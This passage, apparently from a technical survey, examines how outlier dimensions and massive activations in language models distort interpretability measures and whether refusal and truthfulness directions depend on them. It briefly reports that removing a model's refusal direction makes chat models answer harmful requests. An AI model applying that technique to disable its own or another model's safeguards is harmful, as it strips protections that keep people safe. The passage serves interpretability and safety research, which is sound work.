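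The coordinates that dominated similarity mattered far less to the models' predictions. Zeroing those in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the output probabilities, although the gap between their influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions mostly responded to periods and to the first position in the text, where massive activations also usually form.

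### Differences of averages

Researchers can find a refusal direction by subtracting one group's average activation from another's. Any value that is the same in both groups cancels, so a perfectly constant massive activation doesn't affect the direction. But an outlier that varies even slightly can still dominate it.

Suppose an outlier coordinate averages 1,020 on refused requests and 1,000 on answered ones, and 100 ordinary coordinates each differ by 0.5. The ordinary coordinates contain the information the researcher wants, but their combined length in the difference vector is only 5. The outlier's difference of 20 accounts for 94% of the vector's squared length. If a truthfulness direction computed from other prompts has the same 20 in the outlier coordinate and a length of 5 across different ordinary coordinates, the two directions have a cosine of 0.94. A researcher could easily conclude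 that the model represents refusal and truthfulness in nearly the same way.

The difference of 20 could also be due to chance. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts. If two groups of 100 prompts are drawn at random from the same source, their averages on that coordinate typically differ by about 141 · √(2/100), or 20. A systematic difference can be just as uninformative, for instance if it arises because one group of prompts contains more periods.

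### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the next, and so on, without using any labels. Some steering methods take the first component of the activations, or of the differences between paired prompts, as their steering vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that the direction of greatest variance may not be the one that changes the behavior.

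One token can be enough to determine the first component. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much the strongest direction must account for when the researcher doesn't first subtract the average:

share of strongest direction ≥ M / (M + R)

Here M is the squared length of the first token's vector, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. If a text has 101 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the rest, the share is at least 99%. To test the cause, the researchers also removed what the first feed-forward block in LLaMA3-8B adds at the first token. The massive activation did not form, and the activations stayed spread over more directions, with an entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of 0.02. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through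 Dimensionality Reduction*, warn that a few such vectors can hide the structure among the others in a plot.

Outliers can hide information from principal component analysis while leaving it in the model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain most of the variance in activations at selected words. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number dropped sharply to very few where outliers were unusually large. Activation values reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, which showed no sharp drop. Simple classifiers could still read grammatical features, such as tense, from the affected layers with high accuracy.

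Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few learned directions called features, have a related problem. Researchers often judge a feature's importance by how much the model's performance drops without it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starts. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

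This happens because an autoencoder can rebuild one dominant direction in many ways. To produce a vector along the first axis, one run might add the features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), while another adds (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The second coordinates cancel in both cases. If a researcher deletes one feature of a pair, the other's second coordinate no longer cancels, and the model receives an abnormal input. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction, which caused 88 to 100% of the damage. A feature can therefore rank as highly important because of how the autoencoder happened to split a massive activation, and a researcher who uses such rankings to find a "refusal feature" could pick it.

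The standard quality score, total variance explained, hides the problem too. In Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The first component holds about 99.9% of the total, so rebuilding it well is enough for a nearly perfect score.

### When random directions all look alike

To decide whether a cosine is meaningful, a researcher needs to know how large the cosine between unrelated directions would be. If every direction is equally likely, two random ones in OLMo-3-7B have a cosine of about 0.012. That baseline is too low, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A fairer baseline is the 95th percentile of cosines between random directions drawn with the same variances and correlations as the model's activations.

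As part of a project on refusal and moral judgment, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that outliers can make this fairer baseline useless (*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*).

| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | 95th-percentile cosine of random directions | Participation ratio | Participation ratio after standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% (coordinate 458) | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |
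| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% (coordinate 788) | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

In Qwen, nearly all the random directions line up with the outlier dimension, so two directions must be almost identical to beat the baseline. An ethics direction and a separately computed moral direction had a cosine of 0.90, which is far above a baseline of 0.012 but below Qwen's baseline of 0.995. A score below 0.995 doesn't show that two directions are unrelated, because the test can't tell related directions from unrelated ones in this model.

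The participation ratio estimates how many directions the activations effectively use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, then

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Four components with equal variance have a participation ratio of 4. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. Qwen's 3,584 coordinates had a ratio of 1.0.

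That ratio of 1.0 also requires one direction to hold nearly all the variance, but coordinate 458 holds only 59%. Most of the remaining 41% must be in coordinates that rise and fall with it, as one would expect if a single early block writes them in fixed proportions. Deleting coordinate 458 alone would therefore leave much of the distortion in place.

The collapse depends on which tokens are in the sample. In a separate set of 240 texts, Reblitz-Richardson measured the uncorrected ratio at the last token of the request and got 42 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. A result at one token position therefore may not hold at another.

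These measurements all come from one research program that studied four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them. The baseline was useless in Qwen and Llama, while OLMo-3 was unaffected. The underlying distortion is better supported, since Delisle and Tan independently found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in ten models.

### Repairs and their limits

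The most common repair is standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

In the refusal example above, if the outlier has a standard deviation of 141 and the ordinary coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the outlier's difference from 20 to 0.14 and leaves the others at 0.5. The outlier's share of the squared length falls from 94% to less than 0.1%.

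Timkey and van Schijndel compared four repairs by checking whether the corrected similarities between words agreed better with human ratings. Standardization worked best, improving agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the average alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. After standardization, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, which contradicted earlier claims that word meaning degrades toward the end of a model.

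The effect of standardization can depend on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared rankings of LLaMA2 similarity scores before and after standardization. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of English sentences and 0.65 on another.

Standardization can also remove a real signal. A coordinate may vary a lot because it carries useful information, as in some fine-tuned models where a single dimension can perform a whole task. Standardization gives such a coordinate no more weight than any other, and it magnifies coordinates that barely vary and may contain mostly noise. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson ran the same analysis with and without standardization on OLMo-3, which has no dominant coordinate. The conclusion was the same both times, so standardization did not create the result in that model.

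A simpler fix is to leave out sink tokens. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position in Llama-3.1-8B cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, which suggests that other tokens in that model also have massive activations.

Researchers can also remove the dominant coordinates or components. Reblitz-Richardson, as a second check, removed every coordinate that held more than 5% of the variance. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training their autoencoders and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred between runs then rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The number of components to remove is a judgment call. Timkey and van Schijndel found that results depended heavily on it, and that no number gave a significant improvement in GPT-2's last layer.

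Whitening goes further than standardization by also removing correlations between coordinates. If two outliers always move together, standardization shrinks both but leaves them moving together, so they still count twice. With Σ as the matrix of variances and correlations, the whitened cosine of two directions a and b is

cos_w(a, b) = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b / √((aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a) · (bᵀ Σ⁻¹ b))

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used whitening to compare a direction for refusing with one for correct reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. From the middle layers on, the cosine between them was consistently negative, with an average size of about 0.13. The researchers took this as a sign that training a model to reason better pushes it slightly away from refusing. Without whitening, a value this small would be impossible to interpret in a model where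 random directions can have a cosine of 0.995. But whitening needs far more data than standardization, since Σ has about 6.4 million separate entries for a model with 3,584 coordinates, and errors in the directions with the least variance have the largest effect.

Two reasonable ways to correct for outlier dimensions can also lead to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal has less to do with morality than comparison directions do, by measuring how much of each direction lies within a set of three directions for moral content. After standardization, refusal scored higher than the comparison directions (0.20 versus 0.10). When the dominant coordinates were removed instead, refusal scored lower (0.21 versus 0.45 to 0.55). The same reversal appeared in Llama.

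Standardization keeps the outliers at a reduced weight and scales up the low-variance coordinates, while removal deletes the outliers and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson did not choose between the two methods' answers, and concluded that no correction can fix a space with effectively one dimension, so the researcher should change the prompt format or measure at another token. Reblitz-Richardson then measured at the token where the model decides whether to refuse. No coordinate there held more than 5% of the variance.

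### High variance without causal effect

These repairs make geometric comparisons more reliable, but they don't show whether a direction affects behavior. A companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), tested for such effects in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmful request is for help embezzling an employer's funds, and the harmless one is for help handling them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request into the other and scored the effect. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the same effect as copying the whole activation.

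The author first copied only the component with the highest variance in the differences between moral and neutral texts. It scored 0.03 for refusal (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07) and 0.05 for moral judgment. Copying the top three components raised the scores to 0.27 and 0.46. A single direction chosen because it separates harmful from harmless requests scored 0.33 for refusal.

A researcher who relied on geometry alone would have had good reason to choose the inert component. It captured 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, so subtracting averages would have given nearly the same direction. It was also the individual component most closely aligned with harm, with a cosine of 0.35.

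The experiment measured movement along the model's internal refusal and judgment directions, not whether its written answers changed. It covered only one model, OLMo-3, which has no dominant outlier coordinate, so it did not test an outlier directly. But it shows that even without an outlier distorting the variance, the direction with the most variance can have almost no effect. An outlier's large share of the variance is therefore not evidence that it influences refusal.

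## Whether refusal depends on outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension could affect refusals directly, by carrying part of the signal that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. It could also affect them indirectly, without carrying any of that signal, if the network needs the dimension to function properly and compute the signal. To distinguish these cases, researchers first have to locate the signal.

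### From one refusal direction to many

Most work on this question starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction. In 13 chat models, removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, but it is a weighted mix of all the coordinates in the residual stream, so these experiments don't show how much of the direction lies in outlier dimensions.

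Later work found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, answer questions with missing information, and play along with requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. If a single outlier coordinate made up most of every refusal direction, all the cosines would be close to 1.

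A cosine of 0.5 is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the same average, taken over one pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two kinds of refusal are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions have a cosine of exactly 0.5. Much of the similarity could therefore come from the shared pool.

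Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. At the main strength tested, Gemma refused at least 92% of both, so the directions' refusal rates could differ only slightly. The directions differed more in how the model refused. For example, one produced reminders that the model isn't human, and another produced short statements of confusion. The models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety after the direction for safety refusals was removed by Joad and colleagues. They conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core and that each kind adds its own features.

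Models also differ in how much of their refusal behavior one direction accounts for. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a single direction eliminated refusals in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of harmful requests, but in Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5%. A more limited removal in OLMo-3 raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%, so intervening on a direction closely tied to refusal doesn't always reduce refusals.

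The origin of the refusal direction may have nothing to do with outliers. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and found that its refusal direction aligns with the activation changes caused by training on the first few tokens of refusals. Many training examples open with similar words, so they push the activations in similar directions. This would explain how one direction can have such a large effect without any coordinate having extreme values.

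### Which parts of the model write the signal

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues asked which attention and feed-forward blocks contribute to the refusal direction, and which coordinates carry it. They removed the direction from the outputs of selected blocks and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer to 512 test requests. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

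The table compares each limited intervention with removing the direction from the whole residual stream at one point. The last two columns show the effect of also restricting the intervention to some of the coordinates.

| Model | Blocks used | Effect kept | Coordinates used | Effect kept with those coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 51.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 53.1% | 87.8% |
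| Phi4-Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 54.3% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 54.3% | 98.6% |

The results for blocks are fairly convincing. Intervening only on the unselected blocks produced 1.6% of the full effect in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi4-Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so Mistral and Qwen store the signal more redundantly. Repeated searches returned somewhat different sets of blocks, but 8 to 12 blocks in each model appeared every time.

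Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Feed-forward blocks tended to push toward refusal on both kinds of request. Siu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward blocks push steadily toward refusal and that attention adjusts this push according to the request's content.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) seems to conflict with Siu and colleagues' result. It transplanted weights from models trained to refuse into versions without that training. Feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious requests as attention weights did. Both results can be right, because Siu and colleagues measured which blocks respond differently to harmful requests, while the transplants show which weights safety training changed. A model may learn to recognize harm before safety training, which would then mainly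 change how the feed-forward blocks respond to it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that post-training strengthens the writing of refusals in feed-forward blocks but doesn't systematically make harmfulness easier to read from the activations.

Massive activations alone are not enough to produce refusals. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates before and after post-training, so a base model can have the same massive activations as its chat version but refuse far less.

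### Large weights and large activations

Siu and colleagues also looked for outliers among the refusal direction's own weights, one for each coordinate. They found between one (in Phi4-Mini) and eight (in Qwen3-4B). It would be easy to conclude that refusal depends on outlier dimensions, but a coordinate with an unusually large weight in the refusal direction need not have unusually large activations. Its weight is the difference between its average on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones, as this invented example shows:

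| Coordinate | Average, harmful requests | Average, harmless requests | Weight in refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| C | 1,020 | 1,000 | 20 |

Coordinate A is an outlier dimension but isn't part of the refusal direction. Coordinate B has ordinary activations but a very large weight in the refusal direction, if most weights there are around 0.1. Only coordinate C has both outlier activations and an outlier weight, and that weight could come from a chance difference between two samples of prompts.

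Siu and colleagues report no comparison between the refusal weights and the size of the activations, so their outliers could be like B or like C. Tuomi made such a comparison for a different direction, the average of the residual stream. The 20 largest last-layer outlier coordinates held 10 to 23% of that direction's squared length, compared with 0.8% for a direction spread evenly over all coordinates. The overlap was partial, since only about two to five of those 20 coordinates were also among the direction's own 20 largest. The same calculation for a refusal direction would need only the direction and a sample of activations from the same layer and token position.

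### Why half of the coordinates is not a small number

Siu and colleagues ranked the coordinates by the size of their refusal weights and kept the largest until these accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length. That took 51 to 54% of the coordinates. They interpret this as a sign of a privileged basis, meaning the model tends to represent important information along individual coordinates instead of spreading it across all of them.

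Models might well have a privileged basis. Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales the update to each weight separately, which sets the individual coordinates apart from other directions. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with Adam develop much stronger outlier channels than models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. The refusal direction could line up with individual coordinates for the same reason.

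But using about half of the coordinates is not evidence that it does. Squaring gives large weights a disproportionate share of the total, so even a direction with no preferred coordinates has most of its squared length in about half of them. Suppose that a direction's weights are independent draws z from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The weights larger than t in absolute value then hold this share of the squared length:

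share = P(|z| > t) + 2t · φ(t)

Here φ is the Gaussian density. At t = 0.59, about 55% of the weights are larger than t, and they hold 95% of the squared length. The refusal directions need almost as many:

| Squared length to cover | Coordinates needed, Gaussian direction | Coordinates needed, refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44.5% | 40.1–43.4% |
| 95% | 55.3% | 50.9–54.3% |

It is also no surprise that these coordinates keep most of the effect, because coordinates with 95% of the direction's squared length also hold 95% of the average difference between harmful and harmless requests along that direction. This is true of any difference between averages, whether or not it lines up with particular coordinates. The same arithmetic fits another result in the paper, that about 10% of the coordinates keep up to half of the effect, since the largest 10% of weights in a direction with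 Gaussian weights hold 44% of the squared length.

As a control, Siu and colleagues used only the coordinates with the smallest refusal weights, which made up 46 to 60% of all coordinates but produced 1 to 15% of the effect. This control matches the number of coordinates but not the size of the intervention, since the smallest weights account for only 5 to 10% of the direction's squared length. These coordinates would also have little effect in a direction with Gaussian weights.

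However, the directions aren't perfectly Gaussian. If the weights were Gaussian, the outlier cutoff would be about four standard deviations, and a direction in any of these models would have fewer than 0.3 weights beyond it on average. Phi4-Mini's direction has one, which could be chance, but Qwen3-4B's has eight, which is very unlikely to be.

Counting coordinates is also a poor way to detect a few very large weights. If one coordinate held a quarter of the squared length and the rest were Gaussian, the share of coordinates needed to reach 95% of it would fall only from 55% to 51%, Gemma's figure. A few coordinates could therefore matter a great deal in some of these models. To find out, researchers would have to report how much of the squared length the outlying weights hold and test those coordinates separately.

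### What the random rotation tests

Siu and colleagues' main argument that the refusal direction aligns with particular coordinates rests on a random-rotation control. They rotated the direction at random, kept the same number of its largest coordinates, and repeated the intervention on the model's unrotated activations. The rotated direction produced only 0.6% to 11.2% of the full effect, compared with 96.8% to 101.5% for the original direction. They conclude that the result for half of the coordinates depends on the model's own coordinate system.

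The control also changes the direction itself, though, because it rotates the direction while leaving the activations in place. The result is a random direction whose cosine with the original is typically about 0.02 in a space of 2,560 dimensions, so it has almost nothing to do with refusal. Removing it would probably have little effect even with every coordinate included. Siu and colleagues don't show that comparison, so their result could come from either the loss of alignment with the coordinate axes or the use of an irrelevant direction.

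A control could isolate alignment by rotating the activations and the refusal direction together, choosing the largest coordinates in the rotated system, and rotating everything back after the intervention. This would preserve the refusal direction but remove any special relationship to the model's original coordinates. A randomly rotated vector has nearly Gaussian entries, so the same number of coordinates would hold an estimated 93 to 95% of the squared length, compared with 95% without the rotation. The intervention would therefore probably work almost as well as before.

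The original control still rules out one explanation, that changing any half of the coordinates disrupts refusal regardless of direction. If that were true, the rotated directions would also have disrupted refusal.

Siu and colleagues also found evidence against a small set of refusal coordinates. They compared the coordinates where each selected block writes its largest values with those where the refusal direction has its largest weights. In all four models, different blocks wrote to different coordinates, and the largest writes did not line up with the largest refusal weights. They conclude that the refusal direction is the sum of many separate contributions and that the blocks don't share one set of coordinates. This would also help explain why the direction's weights look roughly Gaussian, since sums of many unrelated contributions usually do.

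If refusal depended on a few outlier dimensions, many of these blocks should write to them. However, the comparison uses each block's average output on harmful requests instead of the difference between harmful and harmless ones, so it includes whatever a block writes for every prompt. The researchers also caution that large writes can cancel out and leave an average near zero.

### The token where the model decides

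A chat model begins its answer after a fixed token that marks the end of the user's turn or the start of its own. Since this token is the same in every conversation, differences in its vector come from what attention brings in from the request. Reblitz-Richardson measured activity at this token in four models and found that it varied along only about 9 to 15 effective directions, as measured by the participation ratio.

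Outliers made the participation ratio collapse in the previous section, so they are an obvious possible explanation for these low numbers. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by shuffling each coordinate's values across texts, which keeps each coordinate's variance the same but removes the correlations between coordinates. If one or two huge coordinates caused the low ratio, it would stay low after shuffling.

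| Model | Participation ratio at the decision token | After standardization | After shuffling (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 220 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 14.2 | 210 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 12.8 | 110 |

Shuffling raised the ratio more than tenfold in every model. The shuffled ratios are close to the highest possible values, which are 239 with 240 texts and 127 with the 128 texts used for GPT-OSS. Activity at the decision token is therefore narrow because many ordinary coordinates vary together, not because a few outliers dominate.

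The contrast between positions is clearest in Llama. Its dominant outlier, coordinate 788, stands out at the tokens of the request. At the decision token, standardizing the coordinates lowered the baseline for random directions only from 0.148 to 0.114, so the outlier was not distorting measurements there. In OLMo-3, the largest coordinate at the decision token holds 0.2% of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson examined the outlier's position in detail only in Llama, with OLMo-3 as a check, but the shuffling results suggest the same pattern in Qwen and GPT-OSS.

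The participation ratio depends only on variation, so these measurements can't detect a coordinate that is large but constant at the decision token, though such a coordinate couldn't carry the signal.

The refusal direction looks unlike an outlier dimension. Reblitz-Richardson compared its variance in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS with that of random directions drawn to match the activations, and it ranked in the lowest tenth. A direction made up mostly of a high-variance outlier would rank near the top. But the ranking depends on the texts used, because a direction that separates refused from answered requests will vary little in a sample where the model rarely refuses. For GPT-OSS, the same paper describes the split between refused and answered requests as the main axis of variation at the decision token, which is hard to reconcile with low variance unless the two measurements used different samples.

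### What information drives the decision

Reblitz-Richardson's other paper, which copied activations between similar harmful and harmless requests, also examined what kind of information reaches the decision token. In OLMo-3, copying 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying the single harm direction described earlier reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends mainly on a narrow signal of harm and little on the model's broader moral knowledge.

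The evidence for that contrast is still limited. With 42 pairs of requests, the main estimate of the difference between judgment and refusal was 0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.39), and the interval includes zero. Llama also behaved differently. Its moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while a single harm direction reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. The result for Qwen was inconclusive, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational.

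In both OLMo-3 and Llama, many components contribute to the refusal signal at the decision token. In OLMo-3, the leading attention head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward blocks supply about 38% of the signal in OLMo-3 and 30% in Llama.

Information about harm starts at the tokens of the request, attention carries it to the decision token, and feed-forward blocks help turn it into a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* tested part of this process by changing attention, and found that restoring the later feed-forward blocks reduced the effect on refusals. Anything that disturbs attention can therefore change refusals, even if it contains no information about harm.

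### Direct and indirect dependence

The evidence so far suggests that massive activations don't play a direct role in refusal. At the first token they are the same for every request, base models can have them and still refuse much less than chat models, and they usually form at different tokens from the one where refusal is determined. Outlier features at request tokens are harder to rule out. Coordinate 788 in Llama varies considerably across texts, and nobody has shown whether any of that variation correlates with how harmful a request is.

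Outliers more plausibly affect refusal indirectly, and could do so in two ways. If removing massive activations destroyed the attention sinks, heads that normally contribute little on harmless requests would add unusual input to the decision token. Removing outliers at request tokens could also affect refusal, because normalization would then change the scale of the information about harm that attention heads receive.

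The main refusal heads in OLMo-3 don't seem to rely heavily on sinks when active. According to Reblitz-Richardson, seven of the top ten take at least 95% of their input from the request's tokens. But this doesn't show what would happen to these heads, or to the rest of the network, if the sinks were removed. In models that collapse without their massive activations, refusals would presumably disappear along with the models' other abilities.

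No published study appears to have directly tested whether refusal depends on variation in massive activations or on their constant value. Replacing these activations with their averages, as suggested earlier, would test whether the variation matters. Setting them to zero would then test whether refusal needs the constant value. The zeroing test would preferably use a model that tolerates it, such as OPT-6.7B, after training the model to refuse. Because the rest of the model would still work, any change in refusals would be easier to interpret.

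Researchers need to test outlier features separately at the tokens of the request. They could swap only coordinate 788 between matched harmful and harmless requests in Llama, and compare the change in refusals with the change from swapping other coordinates that move the vector equally far. If swapping coordinate 788 changed refusals more, that would be the first direct evidence that an outlier dimension carries part of the refusal signal.

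## Whether outlier dimensions affect truthful reporting

A refusal is visible in what a model writes, but dishonesty isn't. A study of truthfulness may measure whether a model represents a statement as true, whether its answer is correct, or, as a test of honesty requires, whether the answer matches what it represents. The difference shows when a model names the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

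| Model represents | Model answers | Correct | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

Most research that connects truth with attention sinks or extreme values measures correctness. Work on truthfulness directions comes closer to measuring what a model represents.

### Truthfulness directions before and after post-training

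Du and colleagues looked for a truthfulness direction in the base, SFT and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They used simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and computed

t = (average of h over true statements) − (average of h over false statements)

Here h is the residual stream vector at the last token. They chose the layer by copying activations from a true statement into a matching false one and looking for where this pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". They chose layer 12 for Llama and layer 13 for Mistral-7B.

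The base, SFT and chat versions of Llama had very similar truthfulness directions, but the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the other two. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing the chat model's own refusal direction lowered it to 1%.

The researchers then used t as a probe that estimates the probability that a statement is true as σ(h · t), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They computed t from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They also added t to the activations, or subtracted it, to flip the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, the intervention effect is

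effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If D rises from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8, or 0.8. An effect of 1 would mean that the model always answers "TRUE" with complete confidence. The table gives the results for the chat model, using its own direction and the base model's.

| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Intervention effect, own direction | Intervention effect, base direction |
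|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's truthfulness direction works about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves the internal representation of truthfulness. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

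The probe measures what the model represents, and the intervention shows that the direction can change its answers. Neither measures honesty, because nothing in these prompts gives the model a reason to contradict what it represents. Adding t might change what the model represents or only what it reports, and the model would answer "TRUE" in either case.

The intervention may also be stronger than it looks. Adding t once moves the average false statement to the average true one, but in Llama the researchers intervened at layers 8 to 12. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the shifts could accumulate to about five times the natural difference between true and false statements. The tables compare directions from different models but don't compare a direction with a random vector of the same length.

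### Outlier coordinates in the truthfulness direction

Du and colleagues did not report how much of the direction t lies in outlier coordinates or correct t for the activations' covariance. But their probe accuracies rule out the possibility that an uninformative outlier dominates t.

In the earlier example, an outlier with a standard deviation of 141 differs by 20 between two groups by chance, and 100 ordinary coordinates each differ by 0.5. If the ordinary coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, they separate true from false statements by 25 points on the score h · t, with a spread of about 5. The outlier adds random variation of about 2,820 points (20 × 141). The probe would then do barely better than chance, but the actual probes were right 81 to 99% of the time.

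Whitening, the covariance correction described earlier, would replace t with Σ⁻¹t and cut the outlier's weight in this example from 20 to about 0.001.

High accuracy doesn't rule out an outlier that carries real information about truth. Coordinate 788, the dominant outlier in Llama-3.1-8B, is an obvious candidate. Researchers could calculate its share of the squared length of the truthfulness direction t, set its entry in t to zero, and repeat the probe and the intervention. If both still worked, the direction would not depend on that coordinate.

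Outliers could also matter indirectly, by affecting how attention combines information. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), blocking attention from the key words of a question to all later positions reversed a truthfulness probe's prediction for some answers but not others. Blocking random words of the question changed almost nothing. Some of what a probe reads therefore depends on attention from the question. Sinks help regulate that attention, but this experiment did not block them.

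### Detecting wrong answers from attention sinks

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, propose a detector called SinkProbe. It starts from an attention head's weights, where A_{u,i} is the attention that token u pays to token i. With T tokens numbered from 0, token i's sink score is its average attention from itself and all later tokens:

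s_i = (A_{i,i} + A_{i+1,i} + … + A_{T−1,i}) / (T − i)

Suppose a text has three tokens. The first can attend only to itself. The second puts 0.8 of its attention on the first and 0.2 on itself, and the third puts 0.6 on the first, 0.1 on the second and 0.3 on itself. The first token's sink score is then (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8, the second's is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and the third's is 0.3.

For each head, SinkProbe keeps the k highest scores and discards the tokens' identities. A logistic regression then uses all these scores to predict whether an answer is wrong. The top-ranked sink is almost always in the prompt and is typically the start-of-text token. Lower-ranked sinks are increasingly likely to be in the model's own answer. Most of the highest-scoring tokens are special tokens, spaces or punctuation. In some tests, accuracy improved markedly as k rose from 2 to 5, so the sinks after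 the first one add useful information.

A sink's direct effect on a head's output depends on its value vector as well as the attention it receives. A sink that receives 80% of the attention adds a vector of length 0.08 if its value vector has length 0.1. If its value vector has length 2, it adds a vector of length 1.6 and can dominate the output. Binkowski and colleagues compared attention outputs for wrong and correct answers in Llama-3.2-3B. In the middle layers, the outputs differed most in length where the detector relied most on sink scores, and they infer that the useful sinks tend to have large value vectors. These "computationally active" sinks differ from the usual first-token sink, whose value vector is small, so the detector's success doesn't show that massive activations drive the signal.

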